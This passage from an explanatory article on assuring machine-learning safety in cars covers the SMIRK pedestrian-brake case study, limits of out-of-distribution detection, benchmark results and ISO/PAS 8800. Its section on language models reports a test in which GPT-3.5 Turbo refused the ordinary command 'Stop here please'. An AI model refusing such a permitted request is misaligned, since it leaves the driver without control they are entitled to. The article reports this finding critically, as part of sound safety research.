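An alarm from the OOD detector therefore cancels the braking. This is sensible if the unfamiliar object is a traffic cone, but dangerous if it is an unusual-looking person. Unlike a conventional checker that can trigger the brakes on its own, each additional check here can only make the car brake less often.

### How the detector scores an image

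The OOD detector is an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks that compress an image and then reconstruct it. The first network reduces the image to 1,024 numbers, about 3 per cent of its original size. The second tries to restore the original from those numbers. Training minimises the difference between the two images, so the pair becomes good at reconstructing the kind of image it was trained on and usually does worse on others. For an original with values x₁ … xₙ and a reconstruction with values x′₁ … x′ₙ, the score is the mean squared error:

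(1/n) · Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

SMIRK treats an image as unfamiliar if its score exceeds 0.004. The developers chose this threshold so that the number of validation images rejected would roughly equal the number of outliers in the validation set. The threshold therefore depends on how many outliers they put into their data, which may not match how often unfamiliar objects appear on a road.

The team first gave the autoencoder the whole camera image. This worked for large changes such as nightfall or fog, but a cone on the road barely affected the score, which depended mostly on the background. They then gave the autoencoder only the contents of the box that YOLOv5 had drawn, stretched to a standard shape.

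At close range, the autoencoder could not reliably distinguish pedestrians from cylinders, probably because most training images showed people further away. SMIRK therefore ignores the autoencoder for objects within 10 metres. Once SMIRK has rejected an object, it rejects that object in all later images, so wrongly rejecting a pedestrian once can disable braking for that person for the rest of the encounter.

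### Results with and without the OOD detector

The team generated its images from eight pedestrian models in the simulator's catalogue, with 616 scenarios each, and five geometric shapes, with 20 scenarios each. The training images showed two men and a woman in casual or business clothes, and a cylinder. The team held back another woman, a child, a construction worker, a cube and a pyramid from training to use in the final verification.

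| Verification result | YOLOv5 alone | With OOD detector | Permitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections within 80 m | 330 (0.21% of images) | 23 (0.015%) | 0.1% |
| Missed pedestrians within 80 m | 210 | 2,972 | No separate limit |
| Missed pedestrians within 50 m | 165 (0.18%) | 2,927 (3.2%) | 7% |

Without the OOD detector, SMIRK would have exceeded its limit on false detections. The detector rejected every cube and pyramid and brought the false detection rate well below the limit. But it also rejected 2,762 correct pedestrian detections, all within 50 metres, where braking is most urgent.

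In the published breakdown, misses in the "male" category rose from 54 to 2,600. The construction worker was the only man in the verification data, so he accounts for 92 per cent of the additional misses. YOLOv5 had detected him in more than 99.9 per cent of his images, although he was not in its training data. The autoencoder then rejected some of these detections, presumably because his work clothes looked unlike anything in the training images.

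Borg and colleagues conclude that SMIRK met all its requirements. It did meet the 7 per cent limit, but the paper gives two different limits for another requirement, which covers how often the system misses the pedestrian at least twice in a sequence of five images. The paper first sets the limit at 1 per cent of sequences, but its results use 3 per cent. With the OOD detector, the figure was 2.3 per cent, which meets only the 3 per cent limit.

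The team also tested the whole system in the simulator. SMIRK braked in all 25 scenarios with a pedestrian on a collision course and prevented 23 collisions. In one of the other two, the pedestrian started 20 metres ahead and ran towards a car travelling at 58 km/h, which had no time to slow down. SMIRK never braked in the 13 scenarios with geometric shapes. The results were equally good when the team repeated the scenarios with small random changes.

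These results cannot show how well SMIRK would work on a real road. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated world contains almost no natural variation, because nothing appears in it unless someone scripts it. All the pedestrians had the same radar signature, and all the shapes shared another, simpler one. The team did not systematically analyse which parts of the safety case would carry over to a real vehicle, and it excluded deliberate attacks from the study.

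SMIRK's combination of YOLOv5 and a small autoencoder is now dated. Henriksson and others continued the work with a 2023 paper on out-of-distribution detection in the safety life cycle of autonomous driving, which *Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) cites. Newer detectors often build on large pretrained vision models, but they still have to distinguish unfamiliar objects from unfamiliar people.

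### Other ways to recognise unfamiliar inputs

Reconstruction error is one of several possible scores for detecting unfamiliar images. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that the usual scores do not measure whether an input comes from outside the training distribution.

The simplest score is the network's confidence, which is the highest probability it gives to any class. The detector raises an alarm if this is too low. But confidence measures how clearly one known class outscores the others. It can be low for a familiar photograph containing both a dog and a car, and high for an unfamiliar object that the network classifies as a truck. Li and colleagues tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. On average, confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60 per cent of the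 unfamiliar ones.

Other detectors use distance in feature space. Just before its final decision, a network represents each image as a list of numbers, its features. Engineers calculate the average features μ_c of each class c in the training data and measure how far a new image's features e(x) are from the nearest average. A common version, the Mahalanobis distance, uses the covariance matrix Σ to account for how much the features normally vary:

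d(x) = min over c of (e(x) − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (e(x) − μ_c)ᵀ

This works only if the network has learned features that separate the unfamiliar object from familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Its training had never required it to distinguish dogs from cats. The distance ranked a random dog image as less familiar than a random image from the training classes only 53.7 per cent of the time, barely better than chance.

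Modeling the familiar data directly and flagging improbable inputs can fail, and Li and colleagues use a one-dimensional example to explain why. Suppose that familiar values follow a normal distribution around 0 and unfamiliar ones a normal distribution around 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns the same low probability density to 2 and −2, but the unfamiliar source produces values near 2 about seven times as often as the familiar source does, and values near −2 about 1/400 as often. The model cannot distinguish these two cases without information about the unfamiliar source.

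Engineers can also train several networks and treat disagreement between them as a warning that an input is unfamiliar. Networks trained on little data disagree about many inputs, including unfamiliar ones. With more data of the same kind, their answers become more similar, even for inputs unlike any in that data. In an experiment by Li and colleagues, more training data made this method worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until it was little better than using a single network's confidence.

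Training a network on examples of unfamiliar objects helps it reject new ones that resemble those examples. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, using cups and skyscrapers as examples of objects to reject. It then rejected bottles and cans but had difficulty rejecting hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another of their tests, training a network to give low-confidence predictions for a wide range of outliers reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10 per cent.

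OOD detectors can still be useful despite this criticism, since SMIRK's flagged every geometric shape in the tests. But developers can only measure performance on the unfamiliar objects they choose, and a good result on pyramids is weak evidence of how the detector will treat construction workers.

### When OOD detection cannot be learned

There are also mathematical limits. Fang and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm that trains only on familiar data can learn to detect unfamiliar data. Suppose that a share α of future inputs is unfamiliar. A detector's risk combines its error rates on both kinds of input:

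R = (1 − α) · R_familiar + α · R_unfamiliar

Detection is learnable if a single algorithm, given enough training data, can get arbitrarily close to the lowest achievable risk for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a given set.

If familiar and unfamiliar data can overlap, no algorithm can learn the right detector for every possible pair of distributions. Two worlds could have the same familiar data, but people in costumes might count as unfamiliar in one and never occur among the unfamiliar data in the other. An algorithm would see the same training images in both worlds, so it couldn't tell which detector was needed.

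*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), the longer version of their work, shows that even without overlap, detection based on fully connected neural networks is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images technically meet this condition, but there are so many possible images that a guarantee about ever-growing training sets has little practical value. The paper concludes that nobody should expect one detection algorithm to work everywhere.

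Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reach more encouraging results under stronger assumptions. If every unfamiliar input is at least a known distance τ from all familiar ones, a detector can safely accept anything within τ of a training example and reject everything else. It rejects many harmless inputs at first, but fewer as the training examples cover more of the familiar inputs.

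However, nobody can say in advance how many examples are enough unless there is a limit on how widely the familiar data can spread. A manufacturer would also have to justify the distance τ in its safety case. A distance that excludes a cow on the road may not exclude a person in a cow costume, who may be closer to the pedestrians in the training data.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

Even a perfect OOD detector would not be a perfect safety monitor, because a model can be right about an unfamiliar input, as YOLOv5 was about the construction worker, and wrong about a familiar one. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) distinguish the training distribution from a model's scope, the set of inputs on which it gives the right answer.

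They simulated a perfect OOD detector by giving it the correct label for every image, and tested it on 54 combinations of image data and neural network. When the unfamiliar images showed new classes of object, the detector still missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors in most of the tests, because those errors occurred on familiar images. It did worse with altered lighting, blur and deliberate attacks. It also rejected many correct answers. In one example, brightening the images reduced a network's accuracy from 94 to 80 per cent, so rejecting all the brightened images would have discarded four correct answers for every wrong one.

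Guérin and colleagues therefore recommend judging monitors by how many errors they catch, which developers can do with the labelled images they already use. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) adopts the same distinction for a camera-based system that helps aircraft land.

### False alarms and the brake

A detector's error rates can look respectable while its alarms are almost all false. Suppose that a detector judges one image per second and that an unfamiliar scene, visible in a single image, appears once in 100 hours. The detector catches 95 per cent of unfamiliar scenes and raises a false alarm on 5 per cent of familiar images. This gives:

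- 3,600 × 0.05 = 180 false alarms per hour
- 100 / 0.05 = 2,000 hours between missed scenes.

Over 100 hours, the detector raises 18,000 false alarms and, on average, 0.95 correct ones, so about one alarm in 19,000 is correct. If every alarm triggered the brakes, the car would brake every 20 seconds. To make false alarms as rare as unfamiliar scenes, the detector could wrongly reject only one familiar image in 360,000. A threshold that strict would normally miss more of the unfamiliar images.

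Engineers can require several alarms in a row. If errors in successive images were independent, three consecutive false alarms would occur about once every two hours. But successive images look alike, so a shadow that causes one false alarm will probably cause another in the next image. The third alarm also comes two seconds after the first, and a car at 50 km/h travels 28 metres in that time.

*Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) shows a drawback of such caution in a conventional braking monitor that often needs several urgent scans in a row before braking. In simulation, the monitor missed only 75 of 140,292 avoidable collisions with a braking vehicle ahead. When something crossed the car's path, the monitor braked in 26,276 of 34,663 avoidable cases, or 76 per cent. It classed a narrow object such as a pedestrian as urgent only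 when the gap was already small.

SMIRK avoids most false alarms by running its out-of-distribution (OOD) detector only when radar and YOLOv5 both indicate a pedestrian in danger. If that happened once every 10 hours, a 5 per cent false alarm rate would produce one false alarm every 200 hours. But each false alarm would cancel the braking for someone in front of the car.

A car can respond less drastically than by braking hard. Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, describe three kinds of response:

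- stopping in a controlled way
- switching to a backup, preferably a simple controller without AI
- slowing down, keeping a greater distance and asking the driver to take over.

Slowing down is the most tolerable response to a false alarm, although a car with 180 false alarms an hour would rarely reach normal speed. Handing control to the driver gives them a chance to assess the scene, but it takes time and fails if they aren't paying attention, as in Tempe. Stopping protects against the widest range of errors but can cause a rear-end collision. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) accounts for the loss of service by ending a simulated trip whenever an alarm stops the car, giving no credit for the remaining distance.

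Yang and Wang's own monitor checks whether the pedestrian detector's outputs stay consistent over time. For example, it raises an alarm if a tracked pedestrian suddenly disappears in the glare of a low sun. In 100 difficult simulated runs, the detector failed 31 times without warning, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In the other two, the detector confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue.

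The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary runs. Yang and Wang point out that the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6 per cent of runs, at 95 per cent confidence. At that rate, a car making ten such runs a day would have a false alarm about every three days.

Driving on real roads provides a better estimate. *Scaling Learning-based AEB with Massive Unlabeled Data*, a 2026 paper, describes a learned emergency brake that ran for its first 10 million kilometres without controlling the brakes. Experts reviewed every case in which it would have braked. At an average of 50 km/h, a detector with 180 false alarms an hour would have given them 36 million cases to review.

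### Results on road-anomaly benchmarks

OOD detectors have improved considerably since SMIRK. Researchers often compare them on SegmentMeIfYouCan, a collection of road images with unfamiliar objects. *SAFe* (2026) describes its two parts: an anomaly track with larger objects anywhere in the scene, and an obstacle track with small objects on the road. According to *Uncertainty-Aware Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Pixel-Wise Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025), the anomaly track focuses on objects such as animals and unusual vehicles, and the obstacle track on objects such as boxes and debris.

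Detectors score each pixel. Average precision summarises, across all thresholds, the share of flagged pixels that belong to an unfamiliar object, and 100 is perfect. FPR95 is the share of ordinary pixels that a detector wrongly flags when its threshold is set to catch 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones.

*LARAD* (2026) reports an average precision of 96.59 and an FPR95 of 2.51 per cent on the anomaly track, and an average precision of 90.61 and an FPR95 of 0.07 per cent on the obstacle track. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026), which uses a model pretrained on images and text, comes close on the anomaly track, with 92.83 and 2.89 per cent.

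These strong results do not carry over to every set of images. On another benchmark, Fishyscapes Lost & Found, LARAD's average precision was 77.81, compared with 93.55 for a competing method, PixOOD. This fits Fang and colleagues' conclusion that no single algorithm will be best everywhere.

The benchmarks also contain far more unfamiliar objects than a normal drive. These objects cover about 14 per cent of the pixels in the anomaly track's test images. In the example with one image per second, a detector that wrongly flagged 0.07 per cent of whole images would raise about 2.5 false alarms an hour, and one that wrongly flagged 2.51 per cent would raise 90. The pixel figures do not translate directly into alarms, because a few scattered pixels need not trigger one, but a detector with a low error rate on a benchmark can still cause frequent braking.

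Researchers therefore try to filter out false alarms before they trigger the brakes. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) estimates depth from the camera image and discards anything that lies flat on the road, such as a mark on the asphalt. Another filter removes false alarms along the road's edge, but a stronger setting also removes small obstacles there. For lidar, *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) shows older methods flagging tree trunks in a forest as unfamiliar. Its own method avoids this and still finds objects such as armchairs and yoga mats.

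### Large pretrained driving models

Large models could reduce the number of situations that a driving system is unprepared for. A vast collection of pretraining images probably includes people in costumes, overturned lorries and escaped cattle, even if no test car ever recorded them. A driving model that reasons in words before choosing a path might also infer that a person is likely to follow a ball into the road, even if that exact scene was not in its training data.

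Measurements support part of this argument. *Vision-Language Feature Alignment for Road Anomaly Segmentation* (2026) added features from a pretrained vision-language model to an existing detector. The detector's average precision on Fishyscapes Lost & Found rose from 46.0 to 69.5.

But performance can improve slowly with model size. Li and colleagues compared twelve models on a difficult test in which the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones. For each model, they trained a simple classifier on both kinds of image, an advantage that no real detector has. Even with features from the largest model, pretrained on internet-scale data, the classifier misranked more than 5 per cent of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image. These experiments measure recognition of unfamiliar objects, but a large model may drive safely around an object it doesn't recognise.

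*GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (2026) describes an entry in a simulated driving challenge that combines a large driving model with a separate emergency brake. While developing the brake, the team examined 178 frontal collisions from five evaluation runs, with a median impact speed of 43 km/h. The collisions show that a large driving model can still hit what is in front of it, but they do not show how the model handles unfamiliar scenes, because they were not a sample of rare ones.

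The team's first version of the emergency brake would have triggered at least a second before impact in 38 of 41 frontal collisions. It would also have braked needlessly in 29 of 46 runs without a collision. Much of this needless braking goes unpenalised in the challenge because the scoring does not penalise a car for being hit from behind, but the team warns that such collisions would be a severe hazard on a real road.

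Large models also make it harder to test how a system handles unseen situations. Borg and colleagues could hold back images of a construction worker and be certain that YOLOv5 had not been trained on them. Developers who start from a model pretrained on billions of images may be unable to establish what those images contain, so a test with a supposedly unfamiliar object may only show how the model handles something it was trained on.

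## ISO/PAS 8800: a safety argument for learned components

A manufacturer has to argue that out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors, conventional checkers and test sets together make an ML component safe, because none of them is enough on its own. ISO published ISO/PAS 8800 in December 2024 as guidance on building that argument.

ISO/PAS 8800 focuses on principles for writing a separate assurance argument (ISO's term for a safety case) for each project. ISO says in the introduction that "it is not possible to provide detailed requirements" for reaching an acceptably low residual risk with AI, because vehicles use AI in so many ways and the technology changes so quickly. A manufacturer therefore has to choose and justify its own error rates and dataset sizes.

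### How the specification extends the older standards

ISO/PAS 8800 adapts clauses of ISO 26262 to cover malfunctions, such as a memory fault that changes one of a network's weights. It also extends the concepts of ISO 21448 to cover functional insufficiencies, such as a wrong output for an unfamiliar road.

The additional guidance in ISO/PAS 8800 applies to the learned part of the software and the system immediately around it. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (Skoglund, Warg and colleagues, 2025) explains that ordinary code stays under ISO 26262 even if it prepares the network's inputs. Nolte and colleagues quote ISO's definition of an AI model as a construct that makes inferences or predictions "without being completely defined by human knowledge". This definition excludes purely handwritten rules.

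### The causal model of errors

ISO proposes a causal model for tracing functional insufficiencies to their sources. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) describes one such model, in which limitations in the training data or the network's architecture cause insufficiencies in the network. Certain inputs, called triggering conditions, expose these insufficiencies and produce a wrong output. A later processing step may still catch the error.

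The hands-off driving function that Abbaspour and colleagues analysed can illustrate this chain. In their hazardous scenario, the car is on a road that resembles a motorway and runs close to a real one. The road checker, the component that decides whether the road is suitable for hands-off driving, wrongly locates the car on the motorway. The car offers hands-off driving and the driver accepts. The car then computes a wrong path and leaves its lane.

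The details in this table are invented to show what a full chain could look like:

| Step | Example |
|---|---|
| Root cause | The training data contains few motorway-like roads beside motorways |
| Insufficiency | The network treats wide lanes and a central barrier as proof of a motorway |
| Triggering condition | A road with both features, a few metres from a motorway |
| Wrong output | "Suitable road", with a score of 0.93 |
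| Failed correction | A GPS error puts the car on the motorway, so the map agrees |

The remedy depends on the root cause. More images would help if the data were the problem, but not if the network shrank each image so much that the two roads looked the same. Engineers can also use the chain to look for possible weaknesses before a failure occurs, but they still have to work out for themselves which roads might cause one.

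### Uncertainty in the environment, the model and the argument

Nolte and colleagues describe a 2023 model by Burton and Herd that separates several sources of uncertainty. The environment is complex, unpredictable and only partly known. Sensors observe it imperfectly, and the system that interprets their data is also complex and may use non-deterministic algorithms. All of this makes it uncertain whether the claims in the assurance argument are true.

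For the road checker, the environment is uncertain because a road agency may open an unusual junction. The model is uncertain because nobody knows exactly which features it relies on. The argument is uncertain because the engineers may have wrongly assumed that their test roads represent the whole country, in which case the conclusion could be wrong even if every test result is correct.

Nolte and colleagues describe uncertainty about the argument as residual risk, which developers can reduce but never eliminate in an open world. I think uncertainty about the argument should be kept separate from risk. If one manufacturer has tested a car for 1,000 kilometres and another has tested an identical car for 10 million, the cars are equally dangerous, but the second manufacturer has much better grounds for its safety claim.

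An August 2024 draft of ISO/PAS 8800 includes a way to deal with doubts about the safety argument itself. Its example argument has "assurance claim points", where developers support an assumption, an inference or a piece of evidence.

### Defining the input space

Developers need to define the component's input space, the set of inputs it has to handle. For most components, they can shrink this set by narrowing the operational design domain (ODD). This does not work for the road checker, because even if hands-off driving is limited to divided highways with clear lane markings, the checker has to recognise every other road as unsuitable. Its input space therefore includes any road on which someone might drive the car, and many of those roads will be missing from the training data.

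The definition should also cover the component's starting state. If the checker uses the last few seconds of images, it can give different answers for the same image depending on the images before it. A tester who records only single images could mistake this for non-determinism.

### Deriving safety requirements

ISO's clause on safety requirements includes refining them to manage uncertainty. Abbaspour and colleagues derive nine requirements for the road checker as a proof of concept, including these:

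| Basis | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Robustness | Accuracy falls by less than 1 per cent with GPS errors of up to 5 metres, moderate camera noise and light to moderate bad weather |
| Reliability | At least 99 per cent of classifications are correct, with no more than one false classification in ten hours |
| Fairness | Accuracy differs by no more than 2 per cent between types of area and between dry and wet roads |
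| Safety analysis | The checker computes a confidence score at least five times a second. If it falls below 0.80, the car alerts the driver and starts to slow down within 100 milliseconds |
| Functional insufficiencies | The checker assesses its sensors every ten minutes and recalibrates or switches to other sensors if GPS drift exceeds 10 metres |

The confidence score is the main protection against unfamiliar roads, but it works only if such roads lower the score. Abbaspour and colleagues suggest raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.85 if the risk is too high, but a wrong answer with a score of 0.93 would still pass.

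The robustness requirement limits how much small changes in the input can affect accuracy, so it addresses behaviour that is repeatable but hard to predict. None of the nine requirements specifies that the same input must always produce the same output.

The reliability figures also need clarifying. At five classifications a second, the checker makes 180,000 classifications in ten hours. An accuracy of 99 per cent allows 1,800 errors in that time, but the other limit allows only one. If "one false classification" means a single unbroken run of errors, the checker could place the car on the wrong road for six minutes and still meet both limits.

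### Analysing the dataset for gaps

ISO/PAS 8800 treats a dataset much like software, with its own requirements, design, implementation, verification, validation and maintenance. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives a second-hand account of this life cycle and lists nine properties a dataset should have, including completeness, representativeness, independence and traceability. For example, a dataset is incomplete if it has no night images but the car will drive at night.

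Independence means that information does not leak from the training data into the test data. Suppose a car travelling at 100 km/h records 30 camera images a second. It moves less than a metre between images, so if engineers put one image in the training set and the next in the test set, they test the network on almost the same picture it was trained on.

To find gaps in the data, analysts can use HAZOP, a method from process engineering, and apply guide words such as "no", "less" and "wrong". For the road checker, they might ask what happens if there are no images of roads beside motorways, fewer images taken at night, or wrong labels where a motorway ends. They can also use fault tree analysis to trace a hazard back to missing data. Both methods depend on the analysts' imagination. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues describe HAZOP as reliant on expert judgement and note that fault trees require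 hazards that someone has already defined.

Careful records of the data allow engineers to rule out a change in the data as the cause when two versions of a network behave differently, although chance still affects training.

### Choosing the architecture

Developers then choose measures that limit the effect of wrong outputs. ISO's draft annex on architecture and development covers redundancy, out-of-distribution data, shifts in the data distribution and the calibration of confidence scores. In the road checker, GPS, camera and radar must together confirm the car's location, and the checker gives less weight to any sensor that stops supplying valid data.

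Using different sensors helps with unseen situations if the situation does not mislead all of them at once. A road beside a motorway is difficult because it can look like a motorway to the camera and be so close to the real one that a GPS error could place the car on the wrong road.

The example requirements leave a gap. The robustness requirement covers GPS errors of up to 5 metres, and recalibration starts above 10 metres. A further requirement applies if the position drifts by more than 3 metres within 30 seconds. An error that grows slowly to 8 metres over ten minutes is outside the tested range but triggers neither recalibration nor the drift requirement.

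When the faster drift occurs, the car has to alert the driver and slow to 10 km/h or less. Slowing that much on a motorway could cause a rear-end collision, so the fallback needs its own hazard analysis.

If the confidence score hovers around the 0.80 threshold, hands-off driving may switch on and off repeatedly. Engineers can prevent this by requiring a higher score to switch the function on than to keep it on.

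### Verification and validation

Skoglund and colleagues list test methods that can supplement conventional ones. Engineers can add noise to the inputs, use the network's gradients to search for inputs that cause errors, or ask experts to design difficult cases. For the road checker, such tests can reveal weaknesses on roads similar to known ones, but a search that starts from photographs of motorways is unlikely to produce an unfamiliar type of junction.

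Cross-validation is more useful for detecting the effects of chance in training. Engineers split the data in several ways, train a network on each split and compare the results. If performance varies widely, one network's good score may have been luck.

ISO's draft also has a section on demonstrating safety in the "target execution environment", the hardware and software that will run the network in the car, where small numerical differences can appear.

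### Remaining errors

ISO 26262 treats each software error as something to correct. Under ISO/PAS 8800, as Skoglund and colleagues describe it, developers evaluate the risk from an error, look for its root cause and choose a way to reduce the risk. The root cause may lie in the requirements, the dataset or the model's design.

Repeatability lets engineers replay the recorded input and study the error. If the situation was absent from the training data, they should also check for the same error in similar situations. For example, if the checker accepts an unsuitable road because of its central barrier, they need to know whether it also accepts other unsuitable roads with barriers. Adding only that one road to the training data may not fix the underlying weakness.

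### Monitoring, retraining and re-approval

ISO's clause on operation covers field data, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument, and retraining. Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues suggest monitoring whether the data in service still resembles the training data. One of the measures they mention is the Jensen-Shannon divergence. For training distribution P, live distribution Q and their average M, it is:

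½ · Σ p ln(p/m) + ½ · Σ q ln(q/m)

The Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 0.69 for distributions with nothing in common. If 5 per cent of the training images show rain but 20 per cent of the images in service do, the divergence is 0.027. If a type of road that is absent from the training data makes up one image in 100,000, the divergence is about 0.0000035. Monitoring this divergence can reveal that a fleet has moved to a rainier region, but it will hardly register a rare new road.

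Manufacturers also search their recordings for individual mistakes. According to Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, Waymo uses a separate "Critic" model to flag poor driving and feeds those cases into its simulator. Such a model can find near misses that no passenger reported, though it may miss some of the same things the driving software misses.

According to Abbaspour and colleagues, ISO/PAS 8800 requires a modified AI system to be re-approved before it returns to service. This re-approval is the main safeguard against the effects of chance in retraining. Nolte and colleagues note that networks that keep learning in the car can be subject to "other requirements" under the specification.

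### How numbers and reasons share the work

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design (2025)* notes that ISO shows the assurance argument being developed throughout the life cycle. The argument combines quantitative targets with qualitative reasons, and the road checker shows why it needs both.

The limit of one false classification in ten hours is easy to test. If errors occur at a constant rate, 30 hours without one are enough for 95 per cent confidence. Abbaspour and colleagues also give an example target for the remaining risk of no more than one undesired event, such as a collision, per million kilometres. Testing this directly would take about 3 million kilometres without an event, or 30,000 hours at 100 km/h.

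At that speed, one false classification in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. To meet the risk target, no more than one false classification in 1,000 may lead to an undesired event. The developers might argue that most drivers notice the mistake, or that the car can usually steer safely on the wrong road. They can test parts of this argument in driver studies and simulation, but they need reasons to believe that the drivers and roads in those tests are representative.

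For situations that nobody has identified, the safety argument has to rely more on its qualitative part, which covers general precautions, the quality of the search for gaps, and the manufacturer's ability to respond quickly to new problems.

### A battery estimator with three inputs

Skoglund and colleagues at RISE examined how an independent assessor could combine ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800. The machine learning component they studied estimates how much charge is left in an electric car's battery. If its estimate is too low, the car may overcharge the battery, which can overheat and release gas into the passenger compartment.

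The estimator is a neural network that bases each estimate on the previous 300 measurements of voltage, current and temperature. The proposed design adds a "safety cage", a simple conventional monitor that uses voltage and temperature to block dangerous estimates. Developers can use ordinary functional safety methods for the monitor, but the network also needs the methods of ISO/PAS 8800.

The researchers tested how the network responds to faulty sensor data. Each measurement consists of 64 binary digits, or bits. They forced one bit at a time to stay at 0 or 1 throughout a battery discharge and compared the network's estimates with those from the original data. Testing both values for 62 of the 64 bits in each of the three signals gave 372 faults. The comparison relies on the network giving the same estimates whenever it receives the same data, because otherwise the differences could have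 come from chance.

Faults in the voltage signal caused the largest errors, followed by current and temperature. Forcing a bit to 0 distorted the temperature data more than the other signals, yet faults in that signal affected the estimates least. An engineer could not have predicted this from the input data alone, because the network had learned to give the signals different weights.

When the researchers forced bit 11 of the voltage signal to 1, the estimate was badly wrong only when the battery was below about 44 per cent charge. This happens because of how computers store numbers, as the inputs are scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Bit 11 is already 1 in a value of 0.6, so forcing it changes nothing, but it is 0 in a value of 0.3, and forcing it to 1 quadruples the value to 1.2.

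A simple range check would catch 1.2 because it is above 1. But forcing the same bit to 0 turns 0.6 into 0.15, which looks like a valid measurement. A monitor would have to compare 0.15 with earlier values or readings from other sensors to notice the error.

The study shows that the network is sensitive to common sensor faults, but it is not a complete assurance argument. Skoglund and colleagues leave evaluating the safety monitor to future work. The training data came from only six discharge cycles, and the tested model was suited to room temperature.

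A battery is also a much easier case than a street. Engineers can name the conditions a battery model may not have seen in training, such as cold weather, old cells and unusual charging patterns, and can reproduce most of them in a laboratory. A camera with a million pixels produces three million colour values per image, and no list of physical quantities covers everything that could appear in front of it. The battery monitor can enforce fixed limits on voltage and temperature, but there are few equally simple limits for a street.

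### Who sets the component's targets?

Werling and colleagues find ISO 21448 vague about how to turn a vehicle-level risk criterion into component targets. They criticise ISO/PAS 8800 for assuming that someone has already done this. A component can therefore meet its targets without anyone having shown that those targets make the car safe. The missing factor of 1,000 in the road checker's requirements is an example.

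ISO places hazard and risk analysis at the vehicle level, under ISO 26262, ISO 21448 or more specific standards. This is reasonable, since a component's developers cannot decide alone how much risk the public should bear. The AI system's safety targets can also change during development. If the system cannot meet them, Skoglund and colleagues suggest restricting the operating conditions or adding redundancy elsewhere in the car.

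Nolte and colleagues offer a partial method. In their example, an automated car passes a row of parked vehicles and a pedestrian steps out between two of them. The safety goal is to prevent collisions with vulnerable road users. The analysts find that nobody specified how the car should treat areas it cannot see into. They therefore add a requirement that the car be able to respond to hidden pedestrians, and from it derive a requirement that the training data contain labelled hidden areas.

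The method gives a reason for including these labels in the dataset, but it doesn't determine how many are needed or how often the network may miss one. Nolte and colleagues call for more research on how to derive component metrics from vehicle-level ones. Until that research is done, ISO's division of labour is defensible, but it leaves the manufacturer to do the hardest calculation.

### Language models in the car

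The specification offers less for large language models. ISO says that it focuses on machine learning in general and not on the details of particular methods. In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That*, Feakins, Habli and colleagues (2026) criticise the specification for having only a few short sections on value alignment, which concerns whether an AI system's behaviour matches human values and its intended purpose.

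Their team, from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover, tested an open-source system called Talk2Drive. It transcribes a driver's spoken command, and a language model then selects a script to control the vehicle. The researchers spoke the same 30 commands to the system with each of four models:

| Model | Average delay | Longest delay | Agreement with keyword rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.8 s | 4.6 s | 17 of 30 |
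| GPT-5.2 | 3.1 s | 4.5 s | 21 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.7 s | 5.2 s | 18 of 30 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 17.5 s for the model alone | 105.1 s | 19 of 30 |

At 50 km/h, a car travels 25 metres in 1.8 seconds and almost 1.5 kilometres in 105 seconds. Newer models have replaced all four, so the exact delays matter less than the gap between the average and the worst case.

The agreement figures do not measure correctness. For example, the keyword rules responded to "Please speed up" with a change to the left lane, and all four models did the same. Individual failures are more informative. GPT-3.5 Turbo responded to "Stop here please" by saying that it could not assist. In another test, the transcription of a request to slow down and move right was empty, and Claude Opus 4.5 changed to the left lane.

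An empty transcription is easy to foresee, and a few lines of conventional code could reject it. The same code could pass a clear command to stop directly to a safe stopping function. A manufacturer can identify these measures with the general methods of ISO/PAS 8800, even though the specification does not cover language models in detail.

The data clauses are harder to apply because a carmaker that buys a general-purpose model usually cannot inspect its training data, let alone analyse it for gaps or trace it to safety requirements. Feakins and colleagues therefore put more weight on choosing the model carefully, testing it in the car and monitoring its outputs.

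Language models often sample their words at random, and the team tested each command only once per model, so the results show that a refusal can happen but not how often.

### Conformity as paperwork

Nine of the specification's clauses end with a list of work products, the documents a project must produce. A manufacturer could complete all of them without learning much about its component. One example requirement in the paper by Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues is that the training and validation data for an image-labelling network contain at least 10,000 images, all annotated. A dataset showing only one dry motorway could meet this requirement.

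The paper has other requirements and methods for checking content, so this requirement is not meant to establish safety on its own. But counts are easier to verify than representativeness, and a busy team may focus on what it can easily verify.

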